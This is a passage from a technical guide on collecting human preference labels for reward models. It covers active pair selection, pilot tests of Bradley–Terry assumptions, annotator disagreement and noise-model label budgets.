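The largest reported saving comes from a Google DeepMind experiment, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026). Asghari, Chute and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations but had no RLHF. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The prompts covered topics including writing, coding, mathematics and science. The researchers collected one comparison per training prompt, in batches of 64.

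They tested four methods:

| Method | Model that generates the responses | Pair that receives a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A policy retrained every 400 batches | Two random responses |
| Online | A policy updated after every batch | Two random responses out of sixteen |
| Information-directed | A policy updated after every batch | The most informative pair out of sixteen |

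To find the most informative pair, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. The networks share the main model's features but have different random starting points, so their predictions are similar where the existing labels determine the answer and vary elsewhere. Every network predicts the probability that one response will beat the other in each of the 120 pairs formed from 16 responses. The pair whose predictions vary most is then labeled.

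This rule deals with part of the coin-flip problem. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero and the method skips the pair, because another label would only confirm that the responses are about equally good. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is also 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label is worth collecting. In one example, where the task was to classify a text as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

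The researchers measured each policy's win rate against the starting model on the evaluation prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched offline training on 200,000. At Lambert's prices for human labels, using 180,000 fewer labels would save between $180,000 and $1.8 million.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels. To get this figure, they fit the curve

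win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where a and b are constants, and extend both curves. The offline curve has to reach one billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%. But the win rate here is an average of Bradley–Terry probabilities, which can't reach 100% while reward gaps are finite. If either method levels off earlier, the projection could be far out.

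### Online training or better pairs?

The tenfold saving combines the effects of online training and of choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues call both effects enormous but give a figure only for the two together. Comparing the online and information-directed methods comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing pairs, since both update the policy after every batch and generate sixteen responses. The information-directed method also used a more complex output layer for its reward model, though the researchers found that this layer didn't help the other methods.

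Fresher comparisons explain only part of the gap between the offline and online methods. The online methods trained the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses, while the offline method used random pairs. The online methods also added a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevented the policy from collapsing late in training. Some of the reduction in labels may therefore come from using the same labels better. A developer can't assume that adding an ensemble to an existing online system would cut the number of labels it needs by a factor of ten.

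The labels in the experiment came from a simulator, not people. The simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the gap into a Bradley–Terry probability and used that probability to draw the label at random. The simulated annotators therefore disagreed on close calls, but only in the way the formula predicts. The simulation left out fatigue, differences in standards between annotators, and criteria that change from one pair to the next. The reward models being trained assumed the same formula, and the same simulator was used to evaluate the final policies.

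Real annotators would also slow the procedure down. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and each round must finish before the next begins. At an hour per round, that is 13 days of labelling around the clock. Larger batches would take fewer rounds, but each choice of pairs would be based on older information.

### Null results and human labels

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online training. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection didn't consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help the smallest Gemma model on harmlessness, where some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities but runs with active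 selection didn't.

However, their method first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, and then the pairs with the *largest* estimated reward gaps. Localisation does the opposite. Under Bradley–Terry, pairs with large gaps usually provide little information about the size of the gap. The result is good evidence against that selection rule but weak evidence against choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagrees.

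Other recent results are more favourable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares many selection methods and reports that two new ones give strong results with fewer annotations. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger bonus to pairs whose features past comparisons have covered poorly. After three rounds, the win rate was 74.1%, against 72.5% without a bonus. In a coding experiment, a model trained with the bonus solved 62.5% of easy problems, against 57.6% without it. But neither experiment used human annotators. A reward model supplied the labels in the first, and test results decided which program was better in the second. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also replaced people with a reward model, because new responses appear in every round and paying people to label them would have cost too much.

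The results with human judgements are less encouraging. In the rental-price experiment, active choice made little difference to predictions of real prices. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several algorithms on existing crowd-sourced comparisons of behaviour in simulated control tasks, and none did better with active choice than with random pairs. The paper suggests that the annotators had conflicting preferences, which its single-annotator models couldn't represent. None of the algorithms predicted the human labels well even with random pairs, so the test doesn't show whether active choice or the reward model was at fault. The two problems are related, because a reward model that predicts annotators' labels poorly will also be poor at identifying which pairs they should label next.

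*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a compromise that relies less on live annotators. People carefully verify a small set of comparisons, and AI annotators then label more pairs like those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. This way, people don't have to wait for each training round.

For most developers, the safer first step is to collect comparisons of responses from the current policy, which requires no selection algorithm. They can then test active selection by labelling equal numbers of algorithm-selected and random pairs in one batch, training a reward model on each set, and comparing the two models on a separate set of random pairs. The test pairs have to be random because selection algorithms favour uncertain cases, and accuracy on those is a poor guide to accuracy on the responses the policy usually produces.

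## Testing whether annotators fit the model

The example budget of 207,000 comparisons holds only if annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A developer can check this with a pilot study of a few hundred pairs. The model makes several assumptions, and each needs its own test.

| Test | Assumption it checks |
|---|---|
| Show an annotator the same pair twice, days apart | The annotator's preference is stable, and answers vary only by chance |
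| Reverse the order of the two responses | The choice depends on the responses, not on their position |
| Give the pair to several annotators | All annotators share one set of scores |
| Collect all three comparisons among three responses | One score per response can account for every choice |
| Plot the win rate against the estimated reward gap | The win probability follows the Bradley–Terry curve |

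A single batch of labels covers the first three tests. Two annotators from a larger pool judge each of 400 pairs, and both judge it again several days later, with the order reversed for a random half of the repeats. If annotators change their answers more often in the reversed half, the difference is the order effect. These 1,600 labels would cost between $1,600 and $16,000 at Lambert's prices. Adding a third response to 100 of the prompts gives the triples for the fourth test. The fifth needs a reward model trained on other pairs. The pilot should use the same prompts and models as the full dataset, so that its pairs are equally hard to judge.

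### The same pair twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two AI answers to their own past queries, one of which drew on personal facts about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for answers they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better".

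These rates are compatible with the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator who prefers A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. The model therefore predicts this result for pairs with a reward gap of about 1.4. The sample is small, though, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some participants may also have moved to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice.

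A change in one direction would be a worse sign, such as annotators favouring longer responses more in the second session. General values seem stable. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues re-recruited 530 people who had described two years earlier how they wanted AI to behave, and 92.0% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. Individual judgements were less steady. When participants ranked four models and also scored them from 0 to 100 in the same sitting, the two methods put the same model first only 68.8% of the time.

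Fatigue could also shift answers in one direction. The original PRISM study told the models to keep responses under 50 words, partly to limit fatigue, but this precaution doesn't measure fatigue. A pilot can measure it by repeating some pairs early in a session and others late, then comparing how often annotators change their answers.

Developers should report these rates before and after removing careless annotators, because the filtered rate is too optimistic if they will train on unfiltered labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

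### Order and length

Order seems to affect people only slightly. When Kirk and colleagues showed four models side by side in random positions, participants ranked the model on the far right first in 28.6% of trials, against 23–24% for each of the other positions. In the data that *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examines, people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. Opposite habits in different annotators can still average out to an even split, so a pilot should calculate the rate for each person.

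AI annotators show much larger effects, and in different directions. In the same data, three language models favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. But the AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first response on average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave the first response most of its votes on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. Developers therefore have to measure the effect for the model and instructions they use.

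In the Bradley–Terry formula, an order effect acts like a constant added to the reward gap. An annotator who picks the second response 60% of the time when the two are equally good effectively adds about 0.41 to the second response's score. Randomising the order makes a moderate effect like this nearly harmless, because the constant then favours neither response in the long run and only slightly flattens the curve relating win probability to reward gap. At a reward gap of 1, the better response wins 72.4% of the time instead of 73.1%.

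Comparing accuracy before and after swapping the order of two answers is a poor way to measure the order effect, because accuracy stays the same if as many verdicts go from correct to wrong as from wrong to correct. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, reversed pairs of long answers and found that GPT-4o's accuracy changed by only half a percentage point, but many of its verdicts could still have changed. Counting the verdicts that change is a better measure.

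Length affects people more than position does. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, each extra 100 characters in a model's opening response multiplied its odds of being a participant's favourite by 1.57, equivalent to adding 0.45 to its reward. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, and AI judges chose it in 64.9% of the same comparisons.

A length effect is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, because length is a property of the response and the score can include it. The developer may still not want to reward length. Neither study separates the effect of length from that of content, but a pilot can do so with pairs in which the weaker response is longer, as in *JudgmentBench*.

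### Agreement between annotators

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's first papers on assistants trained with human feedback, both from 2022, OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Those figures describe the annotators and models of that time. *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% agreement among people on 300 pairs.

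Agreement rates can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-written research ideas gave the same answer 44.0% of the time and preferred opposite ideas 10.0% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one had a preference and the other called a tie, so agreement was 44% if those cases count as disagreement and 90% if they don't.

The rate of disagreement also depends on how many annotators label each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred opposite responses, with at least one preference more than slight, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These percentages alone don't show that annotators' tastes differ, because mistakes can also cause disagreement. If four annotators each independently made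 a mistake 16% of the time, they would disagree on half of all pairs.

The better evidence that annotators differ in taste comes from reading the pairs they disagreed on. Zhang and colleagues classified the possible causes of disagreement in 50 such pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
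| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Most of these are reasons why two careful people might disagree. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and even if a reason is plausible, only repeated judgements can show whether the same annotator would give the same answer next week.

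Public datasets can also make annotators look more consistent than they were. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement, so noise estimates based on it would be too low.

### Converting agreement into error

Suppose every pair has one correct answer, and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

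a = (1 − e)² + e²

and solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% implies that each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. With 400 pairs, a measured rate of 73% has a margin of error of about four points, so the implied error rate could be from 13% to 19%.

The conversion underestimates the error rate when some pairs are harder than others. Under the Bradley–Terry model with reward gaps spread evenly from 0 to 4, annotators choose the worse response 17% of the time and agree on 76% of pairs. The conversion gives an error rate of only 14% for 76% agreement, because near-complete agreement on easy pairs more than offsets the extra disagreement on hard ones.

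Shared errors distort the estimate more. Suppose that in a fifth of pairs one response contains a convincing falsehood, and every annotator prefers it. On the other pairs, each annotator independently errs 10% of the time. Any two annotators then agree on 86% of all pairs, which the formula converts to an error of 8%, but the true error is 28%. Adding annotators from the same pool wouldn't reveal the difference. The developer needs someone outside the pool to check the labels, such as an expert with time to verify the facts.

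AI annotators probably share many errors. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, three language models agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs and with people on about 70%. If two annotators have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, the formula becomes

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

If errors are independent, the two agreement rates imply that the models are wrong about people's preferences 11% of the time and people themselves 24% of the time. If people are instead wrong 16% of the time, the 70% figure implies that the models are wrong 21% of the time. Two such models with independent errors would agree on only 67% of pairs, so the rest of their 80% agreement would have to come from shared errors. *TaP* reports agreement of more than 90% between AI annotators, but this is therefore not in itself evidence that they are accurate.

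If there is no single correct answer, e has a different meaning. Agreement of 73% could come from a population in which nobody makes mistakes but 16% of people hold the minority view on each pair. The developer might want to correct errors and preserve minority views, but can't use the agreement rate to tell them apart.

### Separating chance, ties and lasting disagreement

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous, forced choices reveal little about why annotators disagree. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on a pair. Everyone may be choosing at random, or half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may consider the responses equal and pick one only because the form requires it. All three populations produce the same split, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish them.

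Repeated judgements separate the firm camps from the other two cases. Let D_diff be the chance that two different annotators disagree and D_same the chance that one annotator disagrees with his or her own earlier answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

D_diff − D_same = τ / 2

where τ measures lasting disagreement. To define it, count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. Each annotator has an average answer over many repeats, and τ is the variance of these averages across annotators. With two firm camps of equal size, different people disagree half the time and nobody changes an answer, so τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are one half and τ is 0. To separate random choices from ties, the developer has to offer a "no preference" option.

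Measuring τ for one pair takes too many judgements to be practical. To decide with 95% confidence whether it lies above or below a threshold 0.1 away, the guarantee from Saravanan and colleagues requires about 15,000 repeated judgements and 61,000 single ones. But the formula also holds for averages over many pairs. If different annotators disagree on 35% of the pilot's pairs and individuals change 20% of their own answers when asked again, the remaining 15 percentage points are lasting disagreement. With 400 pairs, that estimate would be accurate to within about five points.

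Subtracting the rate at which annotators change their own answers from the rate at which they disagree with each other can estimate lasting disagreement only if both rates come from the same pairs. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their answers, while people in *TaP* disagreed with each other only about 20% of the time. Combining these two figures would give a negative rate of lasting disagreement, which is impossible.

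The formula assumes that one person's two answers are related only through that person's lasting preference. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer will seem to have firmer views than they do, so the pilot leaves several days between sessions. The researchers tested their method only on synthetic data, which has no such memory effect.

### Cycles

If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the answers form a cycle, and no set of scores can match all three. A few cycles are no reason to reject the Bradley–Terry model, because annotators who fit it also produce some by chance. When the three scores are 0, 1 and 2, an annotator who follows the model produces a cycle in 13% of triples, compared with 25% for an annotator who chooses at random.

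With many labels per triple, the developer can use two stricter checks. First, reward gaps must add up. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap is 1, so 88% should prefer A to C. Second, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) are equally common in both directions. A clear excess in one direction is evidence that no single set of scores fits.

Jahan and colleagues measured how often AI judges' verdicts on long answers formed cycles. Among triples where the first two verdicts left a cycle possible, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Chance is a weaker explanation here, because the researchers used settings that remove most randomness and took the majority verdict from three runs. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, a single cycle shows that it isn't following a score.

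*ELSPR* (2025) suggests two causes. When two responses are almost equally good, a judge can't reliably tell which is better. When the responses have different strengths, a judge may favour rigour in one comparison and vividness in the next. More labels help with the first cause but not the second.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that people are inconsistent too, especially on hard pairs. The study gave each pair and its reversed version to different annotators to keep them from relying on memory, so its results combine order effects with differences between people. It estimates that running all its checks with human experts, on 650 questions with six answers each, would cost about $82,000, so a pilot can afford to check only a sample of triples.

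Pooling the answers of consistent people can also produce cycles. Suppose three groups of equal size have these rankings:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two-thirds of annotators can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, even if each annotator ranks the three responses consistently. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if all rankings are equally common, some majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real populations are less evenly divided, so this is close to a worst case. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles in a single language model's preferences, which may come from several coherent rankings. If the same person judges all three pairs in a triple, the developer can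 see whether cycles occur within individuals or only in the pooled data.

### Win rate against reward gap

For the last test, the developer trains a reward model and applies it to pairs not used in training. The developer then groups these pairs by estimated reward gap and plots how often annotators chose the higher-scoring response in each group. The points should follow the Bradley–Terry curve.

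The shape of any departure from the predicted curve suggests its cause. If the curve levels off at 90%, annotators may be giving the wrong answer 10% of the time even on obvious pairs. If it rises too slowly everywhere, the reward model overestimates the gaps. If the order of the responses affects annotators' choices, a plot of the first response against the second, instead of the higher-scoring against the lower, will not pass through 50% at a gap of 0.

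Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were too confident on close pairs. On pairs that most MultiPref annotators called a tie, a Skywork reward model gave its favoured response a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed. Another model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, estimated an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, so the gap did little to help identify divided pairs.

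A good fit on this plot can also hide errors that cancel out. If half the pairs with an estimated gap of 1 have a true win rate of 90% and the other half have 56%, the average is 73% and the point lies on the curve. The developer should therefore draw separate curves for different kinds of prompt, gaps in response length and groups of annotators.

### When one set of scores exists

Pukdee and colleagues give an exact condition for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. There must be a positive number h for each response to a prompt such that, for every pair,

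(how often A beats B) / (how often B beats A) = h(A) / h(B)

The score is then the logarithm of h. One way to guarantee this is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently from two sources. Suppose a good source writes rhymed poems 60% of the time and loose ones 20%, while a bad source writes rhymed poems 30% of the time and loose ones 40%. The dataset will contain a rhymed poem chosen over a loose one in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs, and the reverse in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The rhymed poem wins four times as often, so its reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.4. In general, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one.

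Editing breaks this independence because each chosen response is a corrected version of the rejected one. If the edited version always wins, no finite reward gap matches the data. Edits can also create cycles. One editor might add detail to a brief answer, another might make the detailed answer warmer, and a third might cut the warmer answer back to the original.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether the Bradley–Terry model is appropriate by testing whether the chosen and rejected responses are independent, though they note that this is difficult with high-dimensional data. Such a test would also raise false alarms, because independence is sufficient but not necessary for a set of scores to exist. If a language model generates two responses and a perfect Bradley–Terry annotator picks one, the chosen and rejected responses are usually dependent, because knowing that the rejected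 response was good makes it more likely that the chosen one was very good. The checks on triples test the Bradley–Terry model's predictions more directly.

A mixed population can break the condition even if every annotator follows the model. Suppose half of annotators give three responses scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half have no preference and choose at random. Then 69% of all annotators choose the first response over the second, and 69% choose the second over the third. Adding the score gaps implied by these percentages predicts that 83% will choose the first over the third, but only 74% do.

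### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

When no set of scores matches the annotators, the fit finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, where "closest" has an exact meaning. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the expected loss is the average over compared pairs of

KL(true win probability ‖ Bradley–Terry win probability)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Because the loss is an average over comparisons, pairs that annotators compare more often count for more.

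The three groups whose majorities form a cycle show how much the weighting can matter. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score, so it predicts an even split on pairs where the true split is 67 to 33. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the fit matches both pairs perfectly but predicts that 80% will prefer A to C, when 33% do, and the error can't be detected from the training data because A is never compared with C.

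In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues trained a small neural network on labels from two populations, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that didn't. They altered the second population's choices so that the same set of scores fit both populations best.

| Labels | Average error in pair probabilities, correct model | Average error in pair probabilities, wrong model |
|---|---|---|
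| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The learned scores approached the same target under the correct and the wrong model, and at 131,072 labels they were slightly closer to it under the wrong one. But the wrong model's error in pair probabilities was still 0.066, more than twice the correct model's. A developer who checked only whether the scores had stopped changing would miss this error.

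Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the weighting can even change which response comes out on top. Two groups of equal size score responses X, Y and Z as follows:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If Z makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset, and X and Y are equally common, the fit ranks Y above X. If Z makes up 4%, it ranks X above Y, even with unlimited labels. The fit orders responses by how often annotators prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. Annotators prefer X to Z 57% of the time and Y to Z 52% of the time, so adding more of Z raises X relative to Y. The example relies on X and Y being almost tied in direct comparisons, and pairs with a clear majority would be less sensitive to the share of Z. The researchers derive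 the result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same argument applies to reward models.

### Mixed populations and annotator identities

If each person gives only one anonymous comparison, developers can't discover the groups in a mixed population, however many comparisons they collect. Suppose half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so their comparison data are identical.

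A single full ranking from each person would distinguish the two populations, because B is always in the middle in the first and C in the second. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. The theorem applies when comparisons aren't linked by annotator. If the developer records who made each comparison and each person judges several pairs, their combined answers provide similar information. For example, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but C to B in the second.

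We can't infer the average reward across people from anonymous comparisons either. Suppose a quarter of users strongly prefer A, with a reward gap of 6, and the rest slightly prefer B, with a gap of 0.69. The choices split almost exactly 50–50, although the average reward is about 1 higher for A. If we swap A and B, the choices split the same way, but the average reward is higher for B.

Shirali and colleagues show that a second label from the same person is enough for an approximate correction, because the two labels together give information about how much preferences vary between people. To learn the best average policy exactly, their direct method needs feedback on each pair of responses from every type of user, and it discards the pairs on which the types disagree. They prove that no direct method of this kind can use those pairs and still guarantee learning the best average policy.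 Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this waste but takes more computation and storage.

AI models are a poor substitute for people in this part of the pilot. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. When it read the participant's conversations with four models, it recovered the overall ranking of the models almost perfectly but identified the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own scores matched their rankings 68.8% of the time.

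Identifying individual annotators may still have only modest practical value. Kirk and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also learned from each participant's own earlier ratings. In a blind choice among four opening responses, participants picked the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5% and the untuned model 22.0%, so most of the gain came from preferences that participants shared. The result could differ in a population more divided over values, but a developer can test this only if the dataset records who made each comparison.

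## Working out what label errors cost

A pilot study might show that annotators are wrong 16% of the time. The developer can't tell from this rate alone how many extra comparisons to buy, because that depends on which comparisons the annotators get wrong. Learning theorists distinguish several noise models, in which the errors range from harmless slips to mistakes that no amount of data can correct.

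The baseline is an annotator who is never wrong. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) applies a classical result to show that learning a linear reward with d features then takes about d/ε comparisons if at most a fraction ε of new pairs are to be misordered. With 1,000 features and a 5% error target, that is 20,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

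### Random flips

Under random label noise, an annotator gives the wrong answer with the same probability η on every pair, independently of all other answers. Someone who understands every pair but sometimes clicks the wrong button fits this model.

Count each vote for the better response as +1 and each vote for the worse one as −1. The average vote is then 1 − 2η. Detecting an average of size s against chance variation takes about 1/s² votes, so random flips multiply the number of labels by about

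1 / (1 − 2η)²

The factor is 2.2 when η is 16%, 4 when it is 25% and 25 when it is 40%. The 20,000 comparisons become about 43,000 at 16% and 80,000 at 25%.

A planner shouldn't multiply a Bradley–Terry budget by this factor using the raw error rate from a pilot, because the budget already allows for some errors. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose the worse response 17% of the time when reward gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the example budget of 207,000 comparisons accounts for that. Only additional errors, such as wrong clicks on obvious pairs, raise the budget further.

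Those additional errors increase the number of labels needed most when the developer wants to measure wide gaps. At a gap of 4, fewer than 2% of Bradley–Terry annotators dissent, and the developer estimates the gap's size from how often they do. If annotators also misclick 16% of the time, the misclicks far outnumber the real dissent, and measuring the gap takes about 17 times as many labels. Averaged over gaps up to 4, misclicks at 16% multiply the number of labels needed by 2.8, to about 580,000, and misclicks at 25% multiply it by 5.5, to about 1.1 million.

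These figures assume that the developer knows the misclick rate and includes it in the model. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to that one pair would still score the better response higher, but the observed win rate of 83% would give an estimated gap of 1.6 instead of 4.

### Error rates that vary between pairs

Under bounded noise, the probability that a label is flipped can differ from pair to pair but never exceeds some η below one half. An annotator who mislabels 5% of coding comparisons and 25% of medical ones fits this model with η = 25%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning needs no more labels than it would if every label were flipped at random with probability η. The difficulty is computational, since the fast algorithms known to Xu and colleagues need far more labels.

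Bounded noise does little harm to a ranking. Xu and colleagues rank N items from noisy comparisons using a sorting algorithm by Braverman and Mossel, which leaves a number of misordered pairs proportional to N. The total number of pairs grows as N², so the share that is misordered shrinks towards zero. In Ranking-Regression, the method that combines a ranking with a few direct scores, these mistakes add about 1/√N to the squared error. When the number of features, d, is more than four, this is smaller than the N^(−2/d) term that the method has even with a perfect ranking.

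Bounded noise rules out pairs on which annotators choose at random, but real annotators do this on near-ties. The Tsybakov condition allows such pairs if they are rare. For every t up to one half, the share of pairs with a flip probability of at least 1/2 − t must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)), as in the margin condition used earlier to bound regret. Bradley–Terry annotators with gaps spread evenly from 0 to 4 satisfy it with α = 1/2. Their flip probability is within t of one half when the gap is below about 4t, and a share t of the pairs have gaps that small. If the developer removes all pairs with a gap below 1, the same annotators satisfy the stricter bounded-noise condition with η = 27%.

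Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, write the condition with a parameter κ, which equals 1/α. Bounded noise is the case κ = 1. They put the cost of an established active method at about

d · (1/ε)^(2κ − 2)

labels, omitting logarithms and a factor that depends on the distribution of examples. With 1,000 features and a target of 5%, this is 1,000 labels for κ = 1, 20,000 for κ = 1.5 and 400,000 for κ = 2. The last case corresponds to evenly spread Bradley–Terry gaps, and its 1/ε² growth matches the earlier calculation for active choice when close calls are coin flips.

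Without a limit on near-ties, there is no useful guarantee. Ge and colleagues show this with a dataset that repeats a single comparison, in which the flip probability is within exp(−1/ε) of one half. They estimate that this takes about exp(1/ε) labels, or 485 million for a target of 5%. The true number is about the square of that, because detecting a bias of size t takes about 1/t² labels. This matters little in practice, since misordering such a close pair loses almost no true reward. Ge and colleagues also prove that if the pairs are well spread and satisfy the Tsybakov condition, the number of labels needed grows only as a power of d/ε. The exponent is an unspecified constant divided by α, so the result can't be used to set a labeling budget.

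### Errors that can fall anywhere

The agnostic noise model assumes only that at most a share ν of answers is wrong, averaged over pairs. The errors may follow any pattern. For example, an annotator might judge perfectly except when the worse response is much longer, and then always pick the longer one. On those pairs the flip probability is 1, so neither bounded noise nor the Tsybakov condition applies.

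The usual remedy is to choose the reward function that disagrees with the fewest labels. To get within ε of the lowest possible disagreement, the developer needs up to about d/ε² comparisons instead of d/ε, which in the example means 400,000 instead of 20,000. A more precise version of the bound is

n ≈ d/ε + dν/ε²

If ν is no larger than ε, the second term is no larger than the first and the requirement stays near d/ε. At ν = 16%, the formula gives 84,000. (The table of rates in Xu and colleagues prints the general error as d/√n, which would imply 400 million comparisons. The standard rate is √(d/n).)

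These extra labels improve agreement with the annotators, but not necessarily with the true reward. The learned function disagrees with at most a share ν + ε of the labels, and the true reward disagrees with at most ν of them. The learned function can therefore disagree with the true reward on up to 2ν + ε of pairs, and the 2ν term remains however large n becomes.

No estimate can avoid some floor of this kind. Suppose the labels match one set of weights perfectly. The true weights might still be tilted slightly to either side of that set, and in both cases the labels would be wrong on a share ν of pairs. The two possible truths disagree on a share 2ν of pairs, so any estimate must misorder at least a share ν under one of them.

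Agnostic errors are particularly damaging to active collection. Localisation, which collects answers only for pairs with small estimated gaps, keeps narrowing the band of pairs it uses. Suppose 1% of all answers are wrong and every error falls among the pairs with the smallest gaps. Then a tenth of the answers in the band are wrong when it contains 10% of all pairs, and half are wrong when it has narrowed to 2%, at which point the answers carry no information about which response is better. This is why the fast active rates require ν to be no larger than about the target error.

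The table applies the rates that Xu and colleagues collect to the same example, with constants and logarithms dropped. The fast methods come from two papers by Awasthi and co-authors (2014 and 2016) and one by Yan and Zhang (2017).

| Method | Choice of pairs | Largest ν allowed | Comparisons | Fast enough to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest disagreements with the labels | Random | No limit | 400,000 | No |
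| Fewest disagreements with the labels | Random | About 5% | 20,000 | No |
| Awasthi and co-authors, 2016 | Random | About 5% | 8 million | Yes |
| Yan and Zhang | Random | About 0.6% | 20,000 | Yes |
| Awasthi and co-authors, 2014 | Active | About 5% | 3,000 | Yes |
| Yan and Zhang | Active | About 0.6% | 3,000 | Yes |

All the fast methods assume regularly distributed features, and Yan and Zhang's also requires the feature differences to be uniformly distributed. No fast method in the table handles an error rate of 16% with a target of 5%. Developers minimise the logistic loss instead. This is fast, but it finds the closest Bradley–Terry model rather than the function with the fewest disagreements.

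### Agnostic errors when comparisons support direct scores

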